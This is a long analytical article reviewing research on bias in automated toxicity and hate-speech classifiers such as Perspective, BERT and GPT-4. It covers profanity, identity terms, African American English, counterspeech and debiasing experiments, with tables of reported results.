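For many sites, a large weight on profanity isn't a fault in the labels. A children's forum may want no swearing, and a local newspaper may want its readers to be polite. Surge AI, one of Perspective's sharper critics on this point, accepts that marking all profanity as toxic can make sense when the score is only a first filter and people make the final decision. Jigsaw also promised to measure rudeness, which includes hostile swearing.

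Reading the toxicity score as a measure of hate is a mistake. A vulgar insult to a referee can deserve a higher score than a calm argument that some races are inferior, because it may well be ruder, though hardly anyone would call it more hateful. Hartmann and colleagues found that some researchers use the score to study hate speech or political incivility without mentioning this mismatch. In one test they cite, Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress achieved an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of incivility, whatever the threshold.

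This defence doesn't justify the high scores for friendly swearing, which go against Jigsaw's instructions. The rating form counts very hateful comments as very toxic, so a low score for extreme but polite racism is also an error by that standard.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a user had reported it and the company's model had scored it as likely to be removed. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, because many people had seen the comments before anyone reported them.

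The second trial began in November 2023 and used Perspective. For half of the users, Nextdoor hid every post and comment with a toxicity score of 0.70 or more from the newsfeed, almost as soon as somebody wrote it. The table gives the average number of views per user after the filter started:

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| All posts | 148.4 | 142.7 |
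| Offensive comments | 0.237 | 0.071 |
| All comments | 97.6 | 93.5 |

With the filter, people saw 95% fewer offensive posts and 70% fewer offensive comments. The small gaps in total views existed before the trial. People didn't visit, read or write more, and they wrote as many offensive posts and comments as before. The only other significant change was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments they saw.

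Grüning and Katsaros conclude that hiding posts without telling the people who wrote them doesn't change behaviour, and that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the reason. But there may simply have been too few offensive posts for hiding them to matter. The table shows that without the filter, only about one post view in 1,700 was of an offensive post, so even a perfect filter would have changed very little of what people saw. Results might differ on a site with more abuse, or where people don't use their real names. Nextdoor built the filter and supplied the data, although the researchers controlled the analysis and took no payment from the company.

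The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the trial used Perspective's score both to hide posts and to decide which posts counted as offensive. Hiding a neighbour's friendly swearing would count as a success if the post scored above 0.70. If a polite post about keeping an ethnic group out of the neighbourhood scored below 0.70, the filter could leave it up without that counting as a failure.

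## Which explanation the experiments support

Attempts to repair classifiers help decide between the two explanations. Rebalancing the training comments without changing any labels should help if word counts cause the problem, but should do little if the labels cause it, in which case the labels need correcting. Results so far suggest that word counts are the cause for identity terms, and that labels are the more likely cause for African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. They don't settle the cause for profanity.

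Correcting the labels also changes the word counts, so a successful relabelling fits both explanations. Fixes that don't change the labels are more informative about which explanation is right.

### Rebalancing identity terms

Dixon and colleagues' added passages removed less than a third of the unevenness between identity terms. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, did slightly better without adding any text. Their method, instance weighting, makes some training comments count for more than others:

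weight of a comment = share of all comments with its label / share of comments with the same identity terms that have its label

Of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay", 57.4% were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. The weighting therefore counts a toxic comment containing "gay" as 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17 of a comment, and a harmless one as 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.1 comments. After weighting, 9.6% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, so the word no longer predicts the label.

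The table gives the results on Dixon and colleagues' template sentences. "Unevenness" is their sum of gaps between terms, divided here by the ten training runs, so their 74.1 appears as 7.41.

| Training data | Repair | Unevenness in false positives | Unevenness in misses | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 7.41 | 3.67 | 0.960 |
| Wikipedia | Added passages | 5.29 | 3.07 | 0.959 |
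| Wikipedia | Weighting | 4.80 | 2.49 | 0.956 |
| Civil Comments | None | 3.09 | 3.32 | 0.928 |
| Civil Comments | Added passages | 0.18 | 3.11 | 0.928 |
| Civil Comments | Weighting | 0.09 | 2.54 | 0.922 |

Weighting changed no labels and barely reduced accuracy, so this is strong evidence that counts cause much of the excess weight on identity terms. The near-perfect result on Civil Comments overstates the method's success, though. The weighted model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the template sentences, down from 3.5%, leaving very few errors that could be spread unevenly across identity terms.

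The method assumes that, if there were no prejudice, comments naming a group would be toxic no more often than other comments. This is reasonable for "gay" but not for "idiot", which is usually an insult. Weighting comments that contain "idiot" in the same way would teach the model to ignore the word, so the method's success with group names can't be extended to profanity and insults.

Cruder rebalancing can increase false positives. Reichert and colleagues trained on 50,000 comments of each of four kinds: toxic and harmless, with and without a mention of an identity. In their logistic regression model, the reported false positive rate rose from 0.03 to 0.10 for comments mentioning an identity and from 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. The ratio between the two rates fell from 3 to 1.7, but the difference doubled from 2 points to 4. Half of the new training comments were toxic, compared with about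 8% before, which pushes up the score of every comment. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of balancing identity mentions from the effect of raising the share of toxic comments.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a newer test that avoids this problem. It studied probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. When mentions of identity groups were correlated with toxicity in the training comments, the probes could rate harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Training the probes on comments without that correlation largely removed the effect of identity.

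### Swear words and slurs in the same tweets

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of word in 86,000 tweets from Founta's collection, 37% of which were toxic. The second kind includes slurs, some of them reclaimed, and outdated or objectifying terms for minorities.

| Words | Correlation with the toxic label | Test tweets containing one | Toxic share of those tweets (estimate) |
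|---|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | 0.04 | 5% | 47% |
| Slurs and similar terms | 0.26 | 4% | 98% |
| Swear words | 0.67 | 25% | 93% |

At first sight, raters seem to have taken swearing far more seriously than slurs. But a correlation also depends on how common a word is. If r is the correlation, p the toxic share of all tweets and f the share containing the word, the toxic share of tweets with the word is

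q = p + r × √(p(1 − p)(1 − f) / f)

This formula gives the last column. Slurs were at least as reliable a sign of a toxic label as swear words, but their correlation is lower because they are six times rarer. This is evidence against the label explanation, at least for slurs in this collection, since the raters evidently didn't treat them as milder than swear words.

The order reverses in Davidson and colleagues' keyword-based collection, where the correlation is 0.43 for slurs and 0.26 for swear words. So whether swear words show a stronger correlation than slurs depends heavily on how researchers find their tweets.

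In a related result, all four models that Röttger and colleagues tested handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, but they were right on only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that this is because training data contains plenty of harmless swearing but very few friendly uses of slurs. This is plausible, but they didn't count either.

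### Filtering the tweets or training against the words

Zhou and colleagues then tried to make RoBERTa rely less on such words. One approach was to train it on only a third of the tweets. AFLite, one method for choosing them, drops tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly, since those are the most likely to contain a shortcut. Another, DataMaps, tracks a model during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones.

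The other approach, debiased training, keeps all the tweets. A simple model first predicts each label from the listed words alone. RoBERTa then trains as its partner, and their joint prediction for a label is proportional to

p × b^g

where p is RoBERTa's probability for that label, b is the simple model's, and g is how far to trust the simple model on this tweet. If the listed words already give the answer, RoBERTa has little reason to learn them. After training, the researchers discard the simple model and use RoBERTa alone.

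| Training | Harmless tweets with an identity term flagged | Harmless tweets with a swear word flagged | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10.2% | 64.7% | 0.92 |
| Random third | 9.3% | 67.2% | 0.92 |
| AFLite third | 11.3% | 68.0% | 0.92 |
| Hard third | 6.3% | 62.0% | 0.93 |
| Easy third | 5.9% | 60.3% | 0.92 |
| Debiased against swear words | 14.0% | 43.7% | 0.86 |
| Debiased against all three lists | 11.2% | 44.6% | 0.87 |

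Filtering the training data barely reduced false flags on harmless tweets that contained swear words. The model trained on the easy tweets made the fewest such errors, which fits poorly with the word-count explanation, because swear words and toxic labels were more closely correlated in those tweets (0.77) than in the full collection. But only about 220 of the harmless test tweets contained a swear word, so the difference between false-flag rates of 64.7% and 60.3% is about ten tweets. Filtering also did not properly test the word-count explanation, because the correlation was still 0.58 among the hard tweets.

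Debiased training reduced false positives on swearing by about a third, but it also lowered F1 by 5 to 7 points and slightly increased flags on harmless identity terms. When Zhou and colleagues put the simple model back, accuracy recovered to about 94%. Swear words therefore help a great deal in predicting this dataset's labels, whether or not those labels are right.

Some toxicity labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues list the tweet "I wish I wasn't so annoying like I even piss myself off" as a labelling error, and they suspect that the raters reacted to one word. A model that rightly ignored that word would be marked wrong, so part of the measured drop in performance after debiasing may reflect an improvement in the model.

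We can learn almost nothing from the results for slurs, because the test set seems to have contained only 14 harmless tweets with a word from the slur list. That number fits the false positive rates if the ordinary model flagged 12 of the tweets and the best debiased model flagged 10.

### Repairs for dialect

A classifier can also respond to dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to prevent this with adversarial training. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict abuse, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether the tweet is in African American English. The adversary first learns to guess well. The encoder and the classifier then learn to minimize

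α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5)

with α set to 0.05. The second term rewards the encoder for leaving the adversary with nothing better than a coin toss. The two steps alternate for ten rounds.

| | Founta's collection | Davidson's collection |
|---|---|---|
| African American English test tweets labelled toxic | 71% | 97% |
| Harmless ones wrongly called abusive or offensive | 20.9% → 17.7% | 38.3% → 42.6% |
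| The same for 20,000 other tweets, assumed harmless | 16.4% → 14.3% | 23.7% → 24.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.2% → 80.3% | 91.9% → 90.7% |

The method gained two or three points and lost one on Founta's collection, but it made results worse on Davidson's. Xia and colleagues blame the test, which included only 49 harmless tweets in the dialect. But the method also failed on the 20,000 other tweets, so the small test can't be the whole reason. More probably, the model had too few harmless examples to learn from, and hiding the dialect from a classifier doesn't teach it what harmless tweets in that dialect look like.

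*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025) reports work from 2020 on the same question. Adversarial training had almost no effect on RoBERTa's errors until both dialects had the same mix of labels in the training tweets. Without adversarial training, a model trained on the balanced tweets had about the same disparities as before. This counts against a purely statistical explanation for the dialect disparities, because balancing alone had made a large difference for identity terms.

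The combination reduced the sum of three gaps between the dialects from 0.307 to 0.247. Part of the reduction came from wrongly flagging more tweets in white-aligned English, which is hardly an improvement. The reduction disappeared when Iftimie and Zinn merged their four categories into the two that most toxicity classifiers use, toxic and not toxic.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the labels. They assumed that a tweet should keep its label when rewritten in another dialect, and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate the African American English tweets into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation of a tweet labelled toxic as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

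| Repair | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training against dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hard third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling did best on the first measure and left the smallest gap between Black and white authors, 3.7 points instead of 5.4. F1 fell by less than a point. Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on bad ones.

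Their experiment lacks a control, however. All 954 changes relabelled tweets in African American English from toxic to harmless, so the model would probably have flagged fewer such tweets even if the researchers had picked the 954 at random. They could have tested this by training a second model with 954 random changes of the same kind.

The experiment also comes close to testing the effect of profanity. GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" into "Retweet if you like this!", and the original lost its toxic label. Many of the corrections may therefore concern friendly swearing more than dialect. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the model trained on the relabelled tweets flagged harmless tweets with swear words, which a test of profanity would require.

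### Adding abuse without the usual words

Another possible repair is to train the model on more abuse that doesn't use the common toxic words. Garg and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 toxic sentences that avoided a list of such words, for example "I've seen better work from a kindergartener". They added these to a training set of 4,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and tested RoBERTa on 200 comments from Surge AI. F1 fell from 90.98% to 87.99%. False positives rose from 9 to 15, and misses stayed at 9.

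This result is compatible with the word-count explanation, because naive Bayes predicts something similar. The new sentences raise the number of toxic comments from 2,000 to 3,000, so the share of toxic comments containing any listed word falls by a third and the word's weight drops by ln 1.5, or 0.41. But the model's starting log-odds that a comment is toxic rise by the same 0.41, so the two changes cancel out for a comment with one listed word. Comments with no listed words get higher scores, and some harmless ones will cross the threshold.

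A fairer test would also have added harmless sentences containing the listed words. Garg and colleagues ruled this out because they considered the words toxic in themselves. Yet they say the retrained model correctly classified the comment "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team".

The test is also too small to show much. If, as they seem to say, retraining corrected three of the nine original false positives, then nine other harmless comments must have become false positives. If twelve verdicts changed at random, they would split at least as unevenly as nine to three about 15% of the time. In a larger check by cross-validation, which tests the model on each part of the data in turn, the drop was smaller, from 85.60% to 84.37%.

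The same study seems to offer a simple argument that the number of examples can't explain what a classifier learns. The table shows how well its concept model recognized each kind of abuse:

| Kind of abuse | Training comments | F1 as printed | F1 after matching results to labels by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 17,741 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Obscene | 11,997 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Identity attack | 10,441 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
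| Threat | 5,499 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Sexually explicit | 4,098 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The class labels in the printed figures appear to be mixed up, as noted earlier. As printed, the smallest class scores best, and identity attack scores far below obscene with nearly as many examples, which suggests that the number of examples doesn't explain the scores. Once each result is matched to the class of the right size, the scores follow the number of examples quite closely, and that argument no longer holds.

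The corrected figures aren't strong evidence for the opposite conclusion either, because F1 tends to be higher for common classes. A program that flagged every comment would get an F1 of 0.66 for insults and 0.21 for sexually explicit comments. The number of examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap between obscene and identity attack, since obscene had only 15% more.

### Repairs since 2025

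Newer work makes rebalancing look less reliable. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tried six standard repairs on BERT with Civil Comments, and none improved every measure. Balancing toxic and harmless comments within each group cut the differences in false positives between religions from 5.8 points to 3.1, but raised those between Black and white people from 0.5 to 2.4. These measures compare groups, so they would not show a drop in excess weight that all the groups shared.

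Another of the six repairs swaps the names of groups in the training comments. This made BERT's predictions depend much less on which race a comment named, but it widened the racial differences in how often BERT missed toxic comments from 10 points to 18. Swaps can also change what a comment claims. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, two judges both accepted only 13% of the swaps in one set and 29% in another. One rejected example was a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, which means something else if the couple is straight.

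Wang and colleagues had more success with an attribution method. During training they minimized

prediction error + α × reliance on identity words

where reliance is the share of the score that the method gives to those words. This consistently narrowed the differences in misses between groups and usually cost little accuracy. It required no new comments or labels, so biased labels can't be the only obstacle.

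*UNMASK* (2026) helps to rule out a third suspect, the design of the neural network. It measured how much groups of words affect the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa on Civil Comments:

| Words | Effect in BERT (points) | Effect in RoBERTa (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Idiot", "stupid" and similar | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Ethnic, religious and racial group names | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Terms for racism or supremacy | 49.5 | 49.2 |
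| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 | 47.6 |

The two networks are closely related, but such similar results suggest that the weights come mainly from the data. The third row gives a rare direct measurement of the effect of words about racism, which was about three-quarters that of plain insults. This gap is much smaller than the profanity view suggests. The comparison covers only word groups that the method had picked out as likely shortcuts, so their effects may be larger than those of typical words.

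Other researchers have rechecked the labels. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model disagreed with 597 of 1,922 labels in HateXplain, and two experts found problems in 335 of those cases. That is 17% of all the labels tested, but the experts didn't check the labels that the model agreed with.

Correcting so many labels by hand is expensive. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) therefore uses GPT-4o to relabel the training examples that contribute most to a model's errors. This could bring the profanity problem back, since GPT-4o often flags harmless comments that contain an offensive word. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) instead duplicates existing ratings until the mix of raters matches the population. That would help if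 the original raters were unrepresentative, but not if most people judge friendly swearing too harshly.

Most of the older experiments trained a fairly small network on one collection of labelled comments. They remain a good guide to classifiers made that way, which still make serious errors. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier for Civil Comments correctly classified only 44.0% of harmless comments mentioning Black people.

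The experiments are less informative about large language models that moderate from written instructions. Such a model may never have trained on any of these collections, in which case reweighting the comments in them would not fix it. The size of the problem also varies widely between models. Wang and Song found that changing only the group's name reversed the verdict on 10.5% of hateful test sentences for Hy4 and 0.9% for MiniMax, both current models.

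## Whose harmless speech is flagged

A classifier can treat groups unequally without any information about who wrote a comment, if it gives a large weight to a word that one group uses more often than another in harmless speech.

Suppose 10% of one group's harmless comments contain profanity, compared with 5% of another's. Suppose also that a classifier flags 61% of harmless comments with profanity, the share Surge AI measured for Perspective, and 1% of other harmless comments. Every figure except the 61% is invented.

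| Share of all the group's harmless comments | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with profanity | 10% × 61% = 6.1% | 5% × 61% = 3.05% |
| Flagged, without profanity | 90% × 1% = 0.9% | 95% × 1% = 0.95% |
| Flagged in total | 7.0% | 4.0% |

The first group loses a 75% larger share of its harmless comments, even though the classifier gives a comment the same score whoever wrote it. The gap of 3 percentage points is the difference in how often the groups swear multiplied by how much profanity raises the chance of a flag, or (0.10 − 0.05) × (0.61 − 0.01).

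With a higher threshold, far fewer harmless comments would disappear, but the first group could still lose nearly twice as large a share as the second. If the two flag rates fell to 20% and 0.2%, for example, the first group would lose 2.2% of its harmless comments and the second 1.2%.

If the word alone is responsible for the gap, the gap should vanish when one compares only comments that contain the word. If a gap remains, the classifier is reacting to something else about how the group writes.

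### African American English

Most of the research is about African American English, in which some words that offend other people have everyday uses. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains that "ass" often just adds emphasis, and that many Black speakers use the n-word as a reclaimed slur.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, show that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to two phrases that speakers of African American English regard as harmless. "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. A greeting with the n-word scored 90%, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%.

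The researchers then trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta collections of tweets. Neither collection records the Twitter users' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from 60 million tweets and census data.

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's collection: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
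| Davidson's collection: wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta's collection: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The 46.3% figure has two weaknesses. It covers all tweets that raters hadn't labelled "offensive", including those they had labelled hate speech, so some of the errors may be hateful tweets that the classifier labelled only "offensive". Davidson's collection also has very few harmless tweets in the dialect. But the second row shows the same disparity among tweets the classifier wrongly passed. It was about seven times as likely to pass a tweet that raters had objected to when the tweet was in white-aligned English as when it was in the dialect.

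Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on millions of tweets without toxicity labels. The classifier trained on Davidson's collection gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive on average, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The gap was smaller for 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, where the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors.

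The gap is smaller partly because many Black Americans don't use the dialect in every tweet, or at all. The dialect model may also exaggerate the difference, because it identifies the dialect by its words, and some of those may be words that the classifiers penalize.

Part of the problem starts with the raters. Sap and colleagues had three groups of people rate the same 1,351 tweets. One group got no extra information, one saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and one was told to consider the author's likely race. In 42.5% of ratings of tweets in African American English, raters without extra information judged that the tweet could offend somebody. The figure was 33.1% for raters who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those told to consider race.

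So the ratings depended on what raters believed about the author. The experiment can't show which ratings were right, because three-quarters of the raters were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, the study of 641 raters described earlier, conservative raters and those with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as toxic.

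### Vocabulary or grammar

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained logistic regression models on five collections of tweets, including the two above. They then applied the models to 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets, sorted by the kind of language each author mostly used.

They compared the two groups on all tweets, then only on tweets with the n-word (spelled with a final "a"), then only on tweets with a derogatory word for women. The table shows results for the two collections with the largest gaps. Each cell gives the figure for black-aligned tweets first, then the figure for white-aligned tweets.

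| Training collection and label | All tweets | With the n-word | With the word for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% / 6.5% | 41.8% / 34.7% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9% / 1.9% | 57.8% / 64.5% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% / 8.0% | 8.6% / 6.7% | 92.5% / 96.8% |
| Founta: hate speech | 11.1% / 6.1% | 91.2% / 93.0% | 7.4% / 2.7% |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that matching usually narrows the racial gap but doesn't remove it. That's true of each label separately, but a site that removed tweets with either label would have almost no gap, because in both groups the two labels together cover at least 99% of the tweets with either word. For these words, the inequality comes from how often people use them. The n-word is 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets, and the word for women more than three times.

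But the two words explain only part of the overall gap. The model trained on Davidson's collection flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 points. At most about 4% of black-aligned tweets contain either word, compared with at least 0.5% of white-aligned ones, so the words explain at most about 3.5 points of the difference. The rest must come from other vocabulary or grammar.

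Harris and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained BERT on each of the same two collections, ran it on 50,000 tweets that were very probably in African American English, and reworded about 6,000 that contained swear words. They counted slurs such as the n-word as swear words, so the results combine the effects of profanity and slurs.

| Training collection and label | Tweets with swear words | The same tweets reworded | All 50,000 tweets |
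|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% | 19.9% |
| Founta: hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

Changing the words cut the share of tweets flagged as offensive or as hate speech from 99% to 66% with one model and from 96% to 57% with the other. In one tweet, a user wished that a wrestler would beat "the hell out of" another. One model labeled the tweet offensive and the other labeled it hate speech, but both labeled it normal once "hell" became "h\*\*\*".

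The reworded tweets were still flagged about twice as often as the average tweet in the dialect. Leftover vocabulary probably explains some of this. In a check of 50 tweets, only 78% of the rewordings both removed every swear word and kept the meaning, and "ass" often became "butt", which is not neutral either. Tweets with swear words may also be angrier in other ways.

Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues looked for four kinds of feature, such as "finna" (about to), the habitual "be" in "he be working out", "ain't", and double negatives. The model trained on Davidson's collection labeled 28.5% of all the tweets offensive, compared with 25.4% to 28.7% of the tweets containing each kind of feature.

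However, the study included no Standard English tweets for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gap between dialects comes from swear words. Rewording white authors' swearing would presumably have reduced flags as well.

A newer test has the opposite weakness, because it compares the dialects but doesn't separate out the swearing. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) scored 10,000 tweets in each dialect with toxic-bert, a free classifier from Unitary trained on the Wikipedia comments. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for Standard American English. The average identity hate scores were much lower but proportionally further apart, at 0.046 and 0.005.

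Half of the tweets in African American English scored below about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority of high scores must have pulled up the average. This is more consistent with a classifier that gives certain words a large weight than with one that penalizes the whole dialect. Ghimire also built an online tool with pairs such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". These contain no offensive words, so they would test the effect of grammar alone, but Ghimire doesn't report their scores.

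### Friendly insults

In the dialect studies, words that offend outsiders are often unremarkable to the people using them. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) covers words that are harder to score because they are insults even among friends. LGBTQ people sometimes trade them affectionately, and linguists who study this "mock impoliteness" see it as a way of coping with hostility from others. A program that detects the insult but not its purpose will score the exchange as abuse.

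Dias Oliva and colleagues give ten examples of harmless speech that Perspective flagged and ten of politely worded hatred that it missed. *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, a web page about a later re-test, reports that newer models did somewhat better on these 20 examples but still had difficulty with them. Perspective had got all 20 wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often it misjudges drag queens' tweets in general.

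Lowering the weight of the insults wouldn't solve this problem, because the same words can be affectionate from a friend and abusive from a stranger, and a single tweet often doesn't show which of them wrote it.

### People who report or oppose racism

It is hard to describe an experience of racism without naming a group or using a word such as "racist", and sometimes without quoting a slur. A field study of real posts on a neighbourhood-based social network tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including large language models, and found that all five disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the targets of racism.

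Other users disproportionately flagged posts describing racism too, so classifiers' word weights can't be the whole explanation. Because these posts tend to combine accusation words with identity terms, it's also unclear how much of the effect comes from "racist" itself.

In a follow-up experiment, just seeing this kind of suppression gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and their place in it. The researchers also found that reframing the site's guidelines made people less likely to silence such posts, whatever their politics.

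BuzzFeed News reports that Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, lost access to Nextdoor for 48 hours after she wrote a post criticizing what she termed "racists on Nextdoor". Volunteers who help run the site, not an algorithm, flagged the post under the rule about being "civil and respectful".

People who argue against hatred face a related problem, because they often have to repeat the claims they are rebutting. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether NLP systems can make this distinction, using hateful statements and replies by experts. One reply begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes".

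In this research, replies shared an average of 3.4 consecutive words with the statements they answered. A classifier that adds up word weights gives those words the same weight in both, so it can distinguish the two only by their other words.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
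| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Using Perspective's identity attack score, which sounds better suited to the task, made almost no difference. The insult score left most of the replies unflagged but also missed most of the hate. The test was small, since all the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 90. Gligorić and colleagues report an uncertainty of 7.5 percentage points either way for Perspective's 20%. The rate could be higher on a real site, where people answering a bigot are often angrier than experts are.

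Gligorić and colleagues also report that replies with quotation marks were more likely to be flagged. GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of replies without. This would be surprising, because quotation marks are the standard way to mark someone else's words, but the percentages appear to come from small samples of 2 replies out of 7 and 6 out of 83.

GPT-4's errors varied with the group under attack. It wrongly flagged 12% of replies to hatred of Jewish people, but less than 1% of replies to hatred of migrants. Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference between use and mention to the model, gave examples, and told it to reason step by step. These instructions removed 83% of the wrongful flags, while the number of hateful statements it caught fell by only 3%. The researchers warn that people could exploit this distinction by presenting harassment as opposition to hate.

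Services other than Perspective and GPT-4 have this problem too. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services they audited were too strict with this kind of reply and with reclaimed slurs.

### Whether the groups differ in abuse

Some of these gaps could arise because one group writes more abuse than another, in which case an accurate classifier would flag more of its comments. In *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection*, Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2021) point out that white supremacists post more hate than other people, so equal flag rates for every group would be a bad goal. They instead compare false positive rates, which measure how much of each group's harmless speech is flagged.

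A group that writes more abuse doesn't automatically have a higher false positive rate. The rate could still be higher if the group's harmless comments shared more words with its abusive ones, but the people whose harmless comments were removed would have done nothing wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues judged whole accounts rather than single tweets, and added information about who retweeted whom. Their best model wrongly labelled none of the African American users as hateful. But there were only 136 of them, and a model with a true error rate of 2% would have a 6% chance of making no mistakes on that many.

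Several of the dialect comparisons don't measure false positives, because nobody had labelled the tweets. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were harmless. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, and Davidson and colleagues concede that their results might reflect real differences in abuse.

A difference in how often the two groups post abuse is unlikely to be the main reason for the 13.8-point gap, because abuse is too rare. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. To explain the whole gap, the abuse rate would have to be at least 13.8 percentage points higher in black-aligned tweets than in white-aligned ones, more than four times the top of that range. If "offensive" covers more than abuse, the disagreement is about whether certain words are offensive, not about how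 the groups behave.

Rewording a sentence is a more direct check because its meaning stays roughly the same. Differences in abuse between groups can't explain why "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 89 points higher than "I saw him yesterday". Harris and colleagues reworded thousands of tweets. Each is weaker evidence because the replacements were imperfect, but together they show that the effect isn't confined to a few chosen phrases.

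Matching by keyword answers the objection less completely, because it controls for how often people use the word but not for what they mean by it. Davidson and colleagues expected the n-word to be hostile more often in white-aligned tweets, so a classifier that took context into account should have flagged those tweets much more often. The classifier trained on Davidson's collection labeled 64.5% of them hate speech, compared with 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets, and the one trained on Founta's treated the two groups almost the same.

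Judging whether a tweet is harmless ultimately takes people who know how its author's community talks. Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had Black workshop participants check the labels on racist remarks and on Black users' accounts of experiencing them. Such raters won't always be more lenient. Goyal and colleagues' African American raters called news comments toxic about as often as the control group did, though those comments weren't chosen for their dialect. A better test would need tweets by Black authors who use the dialect, reliably labeled for hate speech. Harris and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no such collection existed.

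## Which hostile speech is missed

Classifiers that react mainly to certain words tend to miss abuse that doesn't contain those words. Perspective gave low toxicity scores to sarcastic television news, and half of the toxic comments that van Aken and colleagues' classifiers missed contained no common swear word or hate word.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments and its classifier treats those with profanity very differently from those without. The 87% and 61% below are Surge AI's figures for Perspective, and the other numbers are invented.

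| Comments | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with profanity | 200 | 87% | 174 |
| Toxic, without profanity | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Harmless, with profanity | 600 | 61% | 366 |
| Harmless, without profanity | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6.9% | 690 |

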